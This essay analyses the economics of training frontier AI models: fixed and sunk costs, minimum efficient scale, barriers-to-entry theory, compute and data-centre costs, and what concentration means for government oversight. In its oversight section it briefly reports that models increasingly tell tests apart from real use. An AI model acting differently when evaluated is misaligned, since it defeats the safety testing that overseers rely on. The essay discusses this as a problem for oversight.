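# Minimum Efficient Scale in Frontier AI Training: Capital Costs, Market Concentration and Oversight

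## Why the cost of training matters for oversight

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models spend very large sums on computing before they have anything to sell. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars, and few organisations attempt it. Economists who study industries with heavy up-front costs use the term minimum efficient scale for the smallest output at which a firm's average cost reaches, or comes close to, its lowest level. These costs also matter to people who worry about the dangers of AI, because if only a handful of organisations can build the most capable models, a government might be able to monitor all of them.

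That hope depends on what keeps the number of developers small and on whether a few developers are easy to watch. A developer is an organisation that trains its own models on hardware it owns or rents. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability any developer has reached at a given date.

### Training, inference and compute

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers, called weights, that determine how a program turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets these weights by repeatedly passing huge quantities of text, images or other data through the model, measuring the errors in its output, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce them. The first stage, pre-training, gives the model its broad base of information. According to Bengio and colleagues, it takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised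 chips. Developers then refine the model in post-training, for example by rewarding good answers. This stage needs less computing but much more human labour.

Inference is the running of the finished model. When someone asks a chatbot to plan a trip, chips in a data centre pass the request through the model's weights and produce a reply. The developer pays for a training run once per model and pays for inference with every request. Large developers also use their computing capacity for research, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that gathers data on the industry.

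The division between training and inference has blurred somewhat. Reasoning systems, which generate intermediate steps before they answer, use more computing on each request and need extra training to generate those steps well. A developer can therefore improve answers by spending more on either training or inference.

*Compute* is the computing capacity that developers use to train or run models. They count the work done in a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The total is simple to work out in principle:

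FLOP = number of chips × operations per chip per second × seconds

In a hypothetical example, 100,000 chips that each complete 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would perform about 3.5 × 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP) in 100 days. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. That is about 24 times as much as OpenAI used to train GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023.

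FLOP measure the computation used to train a model, but two runs of equal size can produce models of very different ability because methods improve. Lawmakers have still favored FLOP as a threshold for legal duties because the count can be estimated before the model exists.

### Fixed, marginal, average and sunk cost

Suppose a baker spends $2,000 perfecting a recipe and $4,000 on an oven, and then sells loaves that cost her $1 each in flour, power and labour. The $6,000 is a fixed cost: it is the same whether she sells ten loaves or ten thousand. The $1 is her marginal cost, the cost of making one more loaf. Her average cost is everything she has spent divided by the number of loaves. With fixed cost F, marginal cost c and q loaves,

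average cost = F/q + c

At 1,000 loaves, the average cost per loaf is $7. At 10,000 it is $1.60, and at 60,000 it is $1.10. It never falls below a dollar, and most of the saving comes early. In practice, average total cost tends to be U-shaped, falling at first and then rising, according to Macmillan's textbook chapter on costs. The baker's average cost would rise once her oven was full and she had to pay overtime.

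A sunk cost is one that a business cannot recover by selling or reusing what it bought. If the baker gives up after a month and sells the oven for $3,000, she has sunk $1,000 in the oven and all $2,000 she spent on the recipe. Sunk costs affect who stays in a market and who enters it. LibreTexts' *Fixed costs and sunk costs* describes a snowboard maker that cannot make a profit but should keep producing, at least temporarily, as long as sales cover its variable costs (those that change with output). Likewise, once the baker has paid her sunk costs, she is better off selling at $1.05 than closing. A rival who has not yet spent anything would see that price and stay out of the market.

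In AI, the trained model is like the recipe and each reply is like a loaf. Training is a fixed cost, and inference for one more request is the marginal cost. The chips are like the oven, in that a developer who owns them can use them for another model or sell them second-hand. But the developer can't recover the months of chip time spent on a training run, and one who rented the chips has none to sell. The developer still has the model, but its commercial value may not last. Epoch AI infers from the small lead of frontier models that a company would find it hard to hold a market advantage at a fixed level of capability, and so faces pressure to keep developing better models. While a baker can use the same recipe for decades, an AI developer may have to pay for a new model every year or so.

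### What oversight requires

Overseeing AI development requires three things, each of which can fail while the others work: knowing who is developing what, judging whether it is safe, and being able to stop or change it.

The first is hard even where everyone knows the developers' names. Bengio and colleagues report that the public and policymakers have limited knowledge of how most advanced models are developed, safeguarded and tested, and know least about systems that companies use only internally. Some of this secrecy protects legitimate trade secrets. It has also grown. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4 in 2023.

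Judging safety relies on evaluations, which systematically test what a model can do and how it might cause harm, and on audits, which formally review whether an organisation complies with a standard. Even assessors with good access can misjudge safety, because results from tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in the world. Bengio and colleagues note that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

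How easily a model can be stopped or changed depends largely on how its developer released it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every user at once. If the company has released an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download the weights, nobody can recall the copies.

Several kinds of organization oversee AI developers, with unequal powers. Legislators set legal duties and decide who enforces them. Regulators collect information and act on breaches. In the European Union, for instance, companies that signed the code of practice for general-purpose AI have committed to report serious incidents to the EU AI Office. Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute study and test models but generally cannot forbid them. Independent groups of technical evaluators see what a developer agrees to show them. In early 2026, most risk management in the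 industry was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to write some practices into law. An overseer that depends on consent saves time if it has three developers to ask instead of thirty, but any of the three can still refuse.

### Two claims

The first claim is that capital cost, the money a developer must invest before it can sell anything, keeps the number of frontier developers low. Testing this claim requires estimating how many developers there would be if that cost fell and nothing else changed. A count of current developers is not enough, because other things might be keeping the number down. Pilz and colleagues observe that access to a great deal of compute does not guarantee a powerful model, because training at that scale is a difficult engineering job that needs talented researchers, and that leading developers increasingly keep their algorithmic advances to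 themselves. If skill or secrecy is the real obstacle, cheaper chips would bring in few new developers.

The second claim is that having fewer developers makes them easier to oversee, because an inspector has fewer sites to visit and an agreement needs fewer signatures. Pilz and colleagues expect coordination to become more complicated as more actors gain the ability to train dangerous models. But the price of a training run gives only indirect evidence about this claim, which concerns the relation between overseers and developers.

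Even if high training costs leave so few frontier developers that a regulator can identify them all, it may be unable to oversee any of them. Suppose a frontier run costs $10 billion and only three companies can raise the money. One trains its best model in secret and uses it only in-house, so the regulator does not know the model exists. The second publishes its model's weights on the day training ends, before anyone has tested them. The third supplies the software that the tax office and the hospitals run on, and ministers will not risk switching it off.

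Oversight can also be feasible when cost does not keep the number of developers small. A hundred small developers might all rent chips from one cloud provider that keeps good records and must hand them over on request. The regulator would then know who was training what and could halt training through that one provider.

### Danger behind the frontier

Both claims, as stated, are about the frontier. Development behind the frontier can also matter for safety, because a capability can remain dangerous after a better one appears.

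Pilz and colleagues give a simple model of why capabilities spread. An investment of i dollars buys a compute budget b = f_h(i), where f_h stands for how much computing a dollar buys. That budget yields performance p = f_a(b), where f_a stands for the efficiency of the training methods. Putting the two together,

p = f_a(f_h(i))

As chips get cheaper and training methods improve, a developer with a fixed budget can achieve better performance (the performance effect), and the budget needed to reach a given level of performance falls (the access effect). For example, training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

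The performance effect helps the biggest spenders stay ahead, so the number of developers at the frontier could remain small indefinitely. Meanwhile, the access effect keeps increasing the number of developers able to reach any given level of performance. An overseer who counts only frontier developers will miss this growth.

The danger a model poses depends on its capabilities rather than its rank. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen is just as useful to that novice after it has dropped from the best in the world to the twentieth best. Defences, however, can improve. Pilz and colleagues take seriously the possibility that developers with stronger models might find and repair software flaws before others use weaker models to exploit them. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a superior model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker one helped to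 design.

Frontier capabilities spread quickly by the standards of lawmaking. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one score. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored about the same as Grok 4 had six and a half months earlier, with just over one per cent of the estimated training compute. Epoch AI marks its compute figure for Grok 4 as speculative, but even a large error would leave a wide gap. Training GPT-4-scale models has also become routine for the leading developers. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single site could complete that many every month.

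Many users of a capability never need to train a model, because once the weights are public they pay only for inference. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that one gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of six to twelve months earlier, though it cautioned that developers may tune small models to the tests, so the true lag may be longer. A developer behind the frontier can also train its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues call this distillation and cite work that used as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot advance the frontier, since it needs a better model to copy, but it helps other developers catch up cheaply.

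Some worrying models cost relatively little to train. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for its language model GPT-3 in the same period. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar biological design tools could help people make weapons. The makers of such a tool would not be included in any count of frontier developers.

Development is therefore relevant to safety whenever it produces a model that could do serious harm, regardless of how that model ranks against others at the time. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest spenders addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time", if those risks come from the most capable models. In their account, governments can prepare defences between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its spread. That period may be as short as four months if open-weight developers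 can reproduce the capability.

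## Minimum efficient scale and barriers to entry in economic theory

A high fixed cost limits the number of firms in a market only if each firm needs a large share of that market to spread the cost over. Economists began to measure that share systematically in the 1950s. They still disagree about whether a cost that every firm must pay counts as a barrier to entry.

### The smallest efficient size

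On a U-shaped average-cost curve, minimum efficient scale (MES) is the output at the bottom of the U. In the 1960s encyclopedia article *Economies of Scale*, Joe Bain, the Berkeley economist who did much of the early measuring, instead described average costs that fall until a plant reaches a critical size and then stay level. He explained that some machines and specialists come only in certain sizes, and a small plant can't keep them busy. Once a plant is large enough to use them all fully, its owner can expand at least as cheaply by building another like it as by enlarging it.

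Costs behave differently when a product's main fixed cost is a design. If the baker opens a second bakery, she has to buy another oven, but she already has the recipe. When a firm never has to pay its fixed cost again, its average cost (F/q + c) keeps falling toward c as output grows and never reaches a minimum.

Economists therefore choose a margin, k, and count a firm as efficient once its average cost is within that margin of the lowest level. MES is then the smallest q for which

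F/q + c ≤ (1 + k)c

Subtracting c from both sides leaves F/q ≤ kc, and so

MES = F/(kc)

The baker has a fixed cost of $6,000 and a marginal cost of $1 per loaf. Her MES is 60,000 loaves with a margin of 10 per cent, 120,000 with 5 per cent and 600,000 with 1 per cent. An estimate of MES therefore means little without the margin used. A sensible margin depends on how large a cost disadvantage a firm can survive, which is smaller where customers compare prices closely.

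Multiplying MES by the marginal cost gives the amount that a firm of that size spends on serving its customers:

c × MES = F/k

At a margin of 10 per cent, the spending on inference needed to reach MES is ten times the fixed cost. A developer that spent $1 billion on creating a model would have to spend $10 billion on running it for users. Cheaper inference would not reduce that sum, because if the cost of a reply halved, the developer would need to supply twice as many replies to reach MES.

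Firms can operate below MES, but their average cost is higher. With the same 10 per cent margin, a firm at half of MES has an average cost of 1.2c, about 9 per cent more than a rival at MES. At a quarter of MES, the gap is 27 per cent.

The formula takes F as given, but in some industries firms choose to raise F to outdo their rivals on quality. Economists call F an endogenous sunk cost in these industries.

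### The size of the market

A large MES leaves room for many firms if the market is larger still. If customers buy Q units in total, the number of firms that can reach MES is at most

Q/MES = kcQ/F

Baumol (1982), in *Contestable Markets*, gives the example of an industry that sells 50,000 units a year, where a firm's average cost is lowest at 10,000 units. Five firms can supply this market at the lowest cost. If customers wanted 500,000 units, it would take fifty firms with the same technology.

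In the formula, cQ is the firms' total spending on serving customers. Suppose a frontier model costs $10 billion to develop and the margin is 10 per cent. If developers together spend $100 billion on inference over the life of such a model, only one of them can reach MES, but ten can if they spend $1 trillion. Training costs could rise tenfold without reducing the number of efficient developers if spending on inference also rose tenfold.

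Bain saw the same effect when he compared countries. Manufacturers in other countries used much the same methods as those in the United States, so their efficient plants were about the same size, but most of their markets were smaller. An industry with room for many efficient plants in the United States might have room for only a few elsewhere.

The ratio is a ceiling on the number of firms, and the actual number can be well below it. According to Baumol, researchers who had measured firms' costs agreed that the average-cost curve has a flat bottom, a range of sizes that share the lowest average cost. If that range runs from 1,000 to 2,000 units, five to nine firms can supply a market of 9,000 units at that cost. With the formula F/q + c, the range has no upper end, and one firm is always cheaper than two, a property called subadditive cost. So when an industry has fewer firms than its ceiling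 allows, the MES alone can't explain why.

### Bain's barriers

Bain defined a barrier to entry as any advantage over newcomers that lets established firms keep prices above the competitive level without attracting new firms. The further they can raise prices before someone enters, the higher the barrier. *Barriers to New Competition* (Bain, 1956) has a chapter each on economies of scale, product differentiation and absolute cost advantages. Bain also counted large capital requirements as a barrier.

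Economies of scale are a barrier to entry even when every firm has the same costs. Suppose a town buys 100,000 loaves a month. A bakery costs $6,000 a month to keep open, plus $1 for each loaf. Two established bakers sell 50,000 loaves each, at an average cost of $1.12, and charge $1.15, so each makes a profit of $1,500 a month. A third baker who expects to win a third of the customers would sell about 33,000 loaves, at an average cost of $1.18. She would lose money at the current price, so she stays out. The other two could raise their price almost to $1.18 and she would still stay out.

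Product differentiation is a barrier when customers prefer the brands they know, because a newcomer then has to charge less or advertise more. Bain noted in *Economies of Scale*, however, that small firms generally could not match the position of large ones just by increasing their promotion budgets.

An established firm has an absolute cost advantage if it can produce more cheaply than a newcomer at any given size, perhaps because it holds a patent or owns the best ore.

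Capital requirements and economies of scale are different barriers to entry, though they are easy to confuse because both involve large sums. A steelworks might cost a billion dollars and supply only 1 per cent of the market. Economies of scale would then leave room for a hundred steelworks, but few people can raise a billion dollars, and newcomers to the industry may have to pay more interest. The claim that capital cost limits the number of frontier developers could mean that the market has room for only a few, a problem that a bigger market would relieve. It could also mean that only a few can raise the money, in which case patient investors would help.

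### Twenty industries

To measure these barriers, Bain sent questionnaires to managers in 20 American manufacturing industries and followed up with interviews. The answers describe conditions in about 1951. He asked how large a plant had to be to reach the lowest cost, and how much costs rose in smaller plants. He expressed the efficient plant's capacity as a share of the industry's total. Where firms sold mainly within their own regions, he used the capacity serving the largest region instead.

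The first two columns below give his results as he reported them in *Economies of Scale*. The third gives the ceiling that each share implies.

| Share of the market supplied by one plant of minimum efficient size | Number of industries | Most such plants the market could hold |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 25 per cent | 2 | 4 to 6 |
| 10 to 15 per cent | 4 | 6 to 10 |
| 5 to 7½ per cent | 6 | 13 to 20 |
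| 2½ to 5 per cent | 3 | 20 to 40 |
| Below 2½ per cent | 5 | More than 40 |

The managers estimated that an efficient typewriter factory supplied between 10 and 30 per cent of the national market, while an efficient flour mill supplied at most 0.5 per cent.

Only about 40 per cent of the industries had significantly higher costs in plants between a quarter and a half of the efficient size. Car making was among those where small plants were at a greater disadvantage, with costs moderately higher in a plant with 5 per cent of its market and much higher in one with 2 per cent. Based on both the efficient plant size and the extra costs of smaller plants, Bain judged economies of scale very important in two industries, moderately important in five and relatively unimportant in nine. He had too little information to classify the other four.

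A company might also save money by running several plants. Bain had usable data on this for 12 industries. He found no saving in half of them and a saving of between 2 and 4 per cent of costs in the rest.

Yet the leading companies were much larger than one efficient plant. The four biggest steelmakers averaged 11 per cent of the national market each, while an efficient plant needed less than 2 per cent. In 13 of the 20 industries, the four leaders were on average more than four times the size that efficiency required. Plants too small to be efficient still produced between 10 and 30 per cent of a typical industry's output.

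These are managers' opinions, and managers may not know what a plant of a very different size would cost to run. Bain called his estimates of the savings from multiple plants extremely tentative. *The Economies of Scale* (Stigler, 1958) avoids relying on opinions by inferring efficient sizes from which size classes of firm gain market share over time, a method known as the survivor test. Bain's sample also left out the industries where scale probably mattered most. He thought economies of large plants were exceedingly important in most public utilities, but had only scattered evidence.

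Even so, the steelmakers are a good reason not to infer MES from the size of the leading firms. If three companies train all the frontier models, the market may have room for only three firms of efficient size, or each may be several times larger than MES, as most of Bain's leading manufacturers were.

### Stigler's definition

Stigler rejected Bain's definition as well as his method. In *The Organization of Industry* (1968), he defined a barrier to entry as a cost of producing that a newcomer must bear but firms already in the industry do not. By this test the third baker faces no barrier, because she would pay the same $6,000 a month as the other two.

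The definition is more reasonable than it may seem. Two bakeries can make the town's bread for $112,000 a month, while three would spend $118,000 to make the same amount. The third baker stays out because the town is too small for three bakeries to produce as cheaply as two, and it would be odd to treat that as an obstacle someone ought to remove. Bain's view also has support, because customers are paying $1.15 for a loaf that costs $1.12 to make and no new competitor is entering to bring the price down.

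Schmalensee (2004), in *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry*, uses a small model to show how far apart the two definitions can be. At a price P, customers buy 1 − P units. Production costs nothing once a firm is in the market, but a newcomer must first sink a cost of Fₑ that it can never recover. Each firm chooses its output in response to the others' (economists call this Cournot competition). If N newcomers join one established firm, they all sell 1/(N + 2) units at a price of 1/(N + 2). Each earns the product of the two, so N newcomers can enter profitably only if

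Fₑ < 1/(N + 2)²

The established firm takes in 1/4 as a monopolist, and the first newcomer would take in 1/9. An entry cost of more than four-ninths of the monopolist's takings therefore keeps everyone out. What the monopolist itself paid to enter doesn't affect how many firms follow, but it does affect whether Stigler would see a barrier. If the monopolist once paid the same amount, he would see none, even though nobody can profitably enter. If it paid nothing and entry now costs only 0.01, he would see a barrier, even though seven newcomers can still enter.

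The model also gives a rough idea of how cheaper entry affects the number of firms. At an entry cost of 0.05, the market supports three firms, including the established one; at a quarter of that cost, it supports seven. The number of firms grows more slowly than the cost falls because each entrant lowers the price all firms receive. If AI developers compete in anything like this way, a large fall in training costs would increase their number less than proportionally.

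Schmalensee prefers Bain's definition for antitrust, where the question is usually whether new competitors would undo a price increase. American courts have used both definitions. In a 1984 case against AT&T, a federal appeals court treated the need for a large capital outlay as an important barrier to entry. Two years later, another used Stigler's definition to conclude that the insurance industry had no barriers to entry.

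Bain and Stigler would disagree about training costs in the same way. If every developer must spend $1 billion on a model before it can compete, Bain would call this a barrier as long as it lets existing developers charge more than their costs without attracting new competitors. Stigler would not, because the existing developers spent the $1 billion too. He would see a barrier if the first developers had collected their training data for free and later ones had to buy licences. A newcomer can even spend less than earlier developers did to reach the same capability, as Moonshot did when it caught up with Grok 4 using far less compute.

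Bain's definition of a barrier to entry better suits the claim that capital costs keep the number of frontier developers small, because that claim predicts who will enter. Stigler's definition is more useful for deciding whether new entrants face a disadvantage that existing developers did not face.

Both definitions concern the long run. In *Why Barriers To Entry Are Barriers To Understanding*, Carlton (2004) criticises the concept of a barrier to entry for leaving out time, and he thinks that without it the concept needs further work to be useful in practice. A cost that delays a competitor by two years isn't a permanent barrier, but two years is a long time in an industry where a model may lose its commercial value within a year or so.

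### Contestable markets

Bain and Stigler both asked how much a newcomer has to spend, while William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig asked how much of that money it could recover if it left. They called a market perfectly contestable if entry is free and exit costs nothing. Baumol used "free entry" in roughly Stigler's sense. Entry may be expensive, but the newcomer can use the same techniques as the established firms, and customers do not consider its product inferior. Costless exit means that the newcomer can sell or reuse everything it bought, losing only ordinary wear and depreciation.

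Suppose the third baker can rent an equipped kitchen for one month. The two established bakers are charging $1.15. She charges $1.14, takes all their customers and sells 100,000 loaves at an average cost of $1.06, making a profit of $8,000. When the others cut their prices, she leaves the market. Baumol called this hit-and-run entry. If it is possible, the established bakers can't keep charging $1.15, even if nobody ever enters.

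If she has to sign a five-year lease instead, the rent is still $6,000 a month, but she can't stop paying it. The established bakers can cut their prices when she arrives, and she will still owe the rent. Knowing this, she stays out. Baumol and Willig (1981), in *Fixed Costs, Sunk Costs, Entry Barriers, and Sustainability of Monopoly*, concluded that sunk costs, unlike fixed costs, are barriers to entry.

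Sunk costs can also discourage entry by making failure expensive. Schmalensee models an industry of many small firms, each of which discovers how efficient it is only after it has invested. For example, the investment might be 40 cents per unit of output, and running costs might turn out to be anything between $1 and $2, with equal probability. If a firm whose costs turn out too high can recover the whole 40 cents, new firms keep entering until the price falls to $1.40. They stop at about $1.83 if half the investment is sunk, and at about $1.89 if all of it is. Schmalensee doesn't count this as a barrier for antitrust purposes, because the firms are so small that even if all the existing ones merged, others could still enter and bring the price back down.

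Contestability protects customers from high prices, but it does not produce more firms. In the town where kitchens can be hired by the month, a newcomer has no opening only if a single baker sells all 100,000 loaves at $1.06. Two bakers would each have higher costs, so someone could undercut them. Baumol warned that high concentration and a long absence of new firms may be signs of good behaviour where the costs of entry are negligible. A frontier with one or two developers could in principle be competitive if others could easily replace them, though an overseer would still have only one or two developers to deal with.

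Baumol presented perfect contestability as a benchmark and said that real markets rarely, if ever, meet it. The market for frontier models falls short in two ways. First, the chip time spent on a training run is a sunk cost. Second, hit-and-run entry works only if the newcomer can start selling before established firms change their prices. An established AI company can cut its prices in a day, but a newcomer must train a model for weeks or months before it has anything to sell.

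## What it costs to develop a frontier model

We need to know an AI developer's fixed cost to work out its MES. Published figures for the cost of a frontier model range from tens of millions of dollars to tens of billions, largely because people use the same words for different costs.

The final training run produces the weights of a released model. Research compute includes that run, smaller experiments, the generation of synthetic training text, and models that the company never releases. A developer's total compute bill also includes inference for customers. The data centre that houses the chips is a separate expense, and its owner has to pay for most of it before it can run anything.

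OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, including about $0.5 billion on final training runs, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). Epoch AI noted in 2025 that OpenAI's total cloud bill for that year would reportedly exceed $15 billion. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $38 billion up front.

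### Training runs up to 2024

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) covers 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023. Each was among the ten models trained with the most compute at the time of its release.

Their main method treats a training run as using up part of the value of the chips. A chip loses value as better ones come on sale, by about 28 per cent a year on their assumptions. The hardware cost of a run is then roughly

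value of each chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the annual rate of loss before compounding. They add the cost of electricity separately. Take the earlier example of 100,000 chips running for 100 days, and suppose each chip is worth $40,000 with its share of the servers and cabling. The hardware is worth $4 billion, and the run uses up about $350 million of it.

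A developer that has to buy the chips needs the whole $4 billion. For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimate that the training run cost $40 million and the hardware cost $800 million. The $40 million belongs in the MES formula because the developer can use the same chips for other models. The $800 million is closer to what Bain called a capital requirement, and is a better guide to who can afford to start.

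As a check, the researchers also multiplied chip-hours by the prices that cloud companies charged for renting chips, which gave costs about twice as high on average. They consider this an overestimate, since most frontier developers own their hardware or have private deals. Both methods give similar growth rates. The cost of a frontier run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 under the main method (90 per cent confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9) and 2.5 under the rental method. Cottier and colleagues extended the trend from GPT-4 to forecast that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027.

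They estimated the full development cost of only four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra, and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. Hardware made up 47 to 64 per cent of the total, research staff 29 to 49 per cent and energy 2 to 6 per cent. The staff share is the least certain. They counted the people credited on each model's paper and, for three of the four models, assumed that a typical contributor spent a fifth of their working time on it. They left out the cost of acquiring data and of the data centre building.

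One estimate assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final training run, to allow for experiments and failed attempts. More recent evidence suggests a much larger multiple.

### Research beyond the final run

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on research compute. Denain and Wu calculated that the final training runs for the companies' released models took 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's $216 million. Epoch AI had earlier estimated OpenAI's share in 2024 at 9.6 per cent of $5 billion.

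The research spending comes from company documents, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the runs. They started from the FLOP that went into each model and converted it to dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves in practice. Denain and Wu assumed 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training and less for reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training in which a model generates many answers and learns from the rewards they receive. They assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The cost of the same run differs almost fivefold between the cheapest and most expensive combinations of these values.

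To account for this uncertainty, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn values. In each repetition they applied the same utilisation and price to every model, reasoning that these depend mostly on the market and the period. If the assumed price is too high, it is too high for every model, so the errors don't cancel out.

A single model can also change the result. MiniMax's video generator, Hailuo 02, may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Excluding the Hailuo models, final runs fall to about 12 per cent of MiniMax's research compute, with a 90 per cent interval of 6 to 24 per cent. That is probably too low, because Denain and Wu could not exclude the research that went into Hailuo. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers only services it bought from other companies, so its true share may be lower than 12 per cent.

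The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, but they would have to be far off for final runs to be the main expense at any of the three companies. They measure spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation performed, because chips sit idle more often during research. The percentages also can't be directly compared with the multiple of 1.2 to 4 that Cottier and colleagues used, because a company's research compute includes basic research and models it never releases.

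The same conversion gives a rough check on the billion-dollar forecast. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 350 million chip-hours. That would cost between $0.5 billion and $1 billion at Denain and Wu's rental prices, and perhaps half as much for a developer that owned its chips. The trend from GPT-4 implies about $0.3 billion for a model released in July 2025, so Grok 4 was roughly on trend. The cost could be well above this range if much of the run was reinforcement learning, which has low utilisation.

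### The total compute bill

Developers' overall spending on compute has grown faster than the cost of final training runs did in the years Cottier and colleagues studied. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $433 million on compute in 2023. According to Epoch AI, it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI puts the growth at about four times a year at Anthropic and three times at OpenAI. It also reported that OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

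These totals combine the fixed cost of research with the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. Epoch AI calls these figures somewhat speculative, because they rest on press reports of the company's projections near the end of the year.

Anthropic's figures for 2026 show a similar pattern. In October it published a prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year, most of it on research and less than a third on serving customers.

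### The data centre

Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion is the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre that a large American cloud company owns and runs. Operating it costs another $0.9 billion a year. Epoch AI combines the two into an annual cost by spreading the up-front cost over the life of the buildings and equipment and adding a return for investors. The total is about $8.5 billion a year, of which servers account for 60 per cent. At that rate, using the entire data centre for a 100-day training run would cost about $2.3 billion, a sixteenth of the up-front cost.

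The annual figure would be about $13 billion if the computing equipment remained useful for three years, and $7 billion if it remained useful for seven. The up-front cost is also uncertain. Another estimate by Epoch AI puts it at $44 billion, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else.

Epoch AI's cost model gives an annual cost of $8.5 million per megawatt, while an earlier version, for a data centre a tenth of the size, gave $10.8 million. Epoch AI also switched to newer servers and updated several prices between the two versions, so the difference doesn't show whether bigger data centres cost less per megawatt.

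### Electricity

Energy is a small part of the cost of developing a model, and this has changed little since 2024. Epoch AI assumes that a one-gigawatt data centre pays 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, runs at 71 per cent of capacity on average and uses 14 per cent more power than its computers do, mainly for cooling. Its electricity would cost about $0.6 billion a year, or 7 per cent of the data centre's total annual cost, so doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of compute by only 7 per cent.

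Getting a large enough power connection is harder than paying for the electricity. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that Google needed 35 megawatts to train Gemini Ultra. Five data centres that Anthropic plans to use will have room for 1,428 megawatts of computing equipment, about forty times as much. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains that a site for such a project needs a large power connection, completed grid work, permits and electrical equipment, so undeveloped land cannot simply replace a prepared site. Anthropic and its partner Fluidstack, which supplies data-centre capacity, worked with several site developers at once instead of waiting for one to prepare every site.

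The wait may be longer where the grid has to grow. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* reports that the head of Britain's National Grid has suggested the country might have to overhaul its network to accommodate data centres. A company can generate its own power on site, though this would probably add to the cost. The largest AI data centres have gone from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, but a frontier model may lose its commercial value sooner than that.

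Lack of access to electricity can therefore keep out even a developer that has the money. In Bain's terms, a company that already has a site connected to the grid may have an absolute cost advantage. A newcomer can get around this by renting capacity from someone with a connected site, if they have any to spare.

### Renting, owning and long contracts

A developer that rents chips by the hour can stop paying when it stops using them, so the cloud company bears the risk of owning them. If better chips appear sooner than expected, or customers leave, the cloud company may never earn back what it paid. The largest owners of data centres, known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), carry much of this risk. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put their expected capital spending on AI for the year at nearly $700 billion, including leases and power contracts for future capacity.

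Renting compute on short-term commitments is expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in revenue but made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. In an updated prospectus, the company attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute on short-term commitments and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations. It stated that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute on multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Part of the difference presumably compensates the owner for the risk that the chips will later sit idle. A shortage of chips would also raise the price.

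A long contract is cheaper, but it returns part of the risk to the developer. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion over about two decades, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That is 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that the company's customers can leave at any time and that its margins would suffer if demand slowed. Anthropic would still owe the payments it had committed to.

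*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company is also moving towards running its own facilities. The company expects this dedicated infrastructure to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

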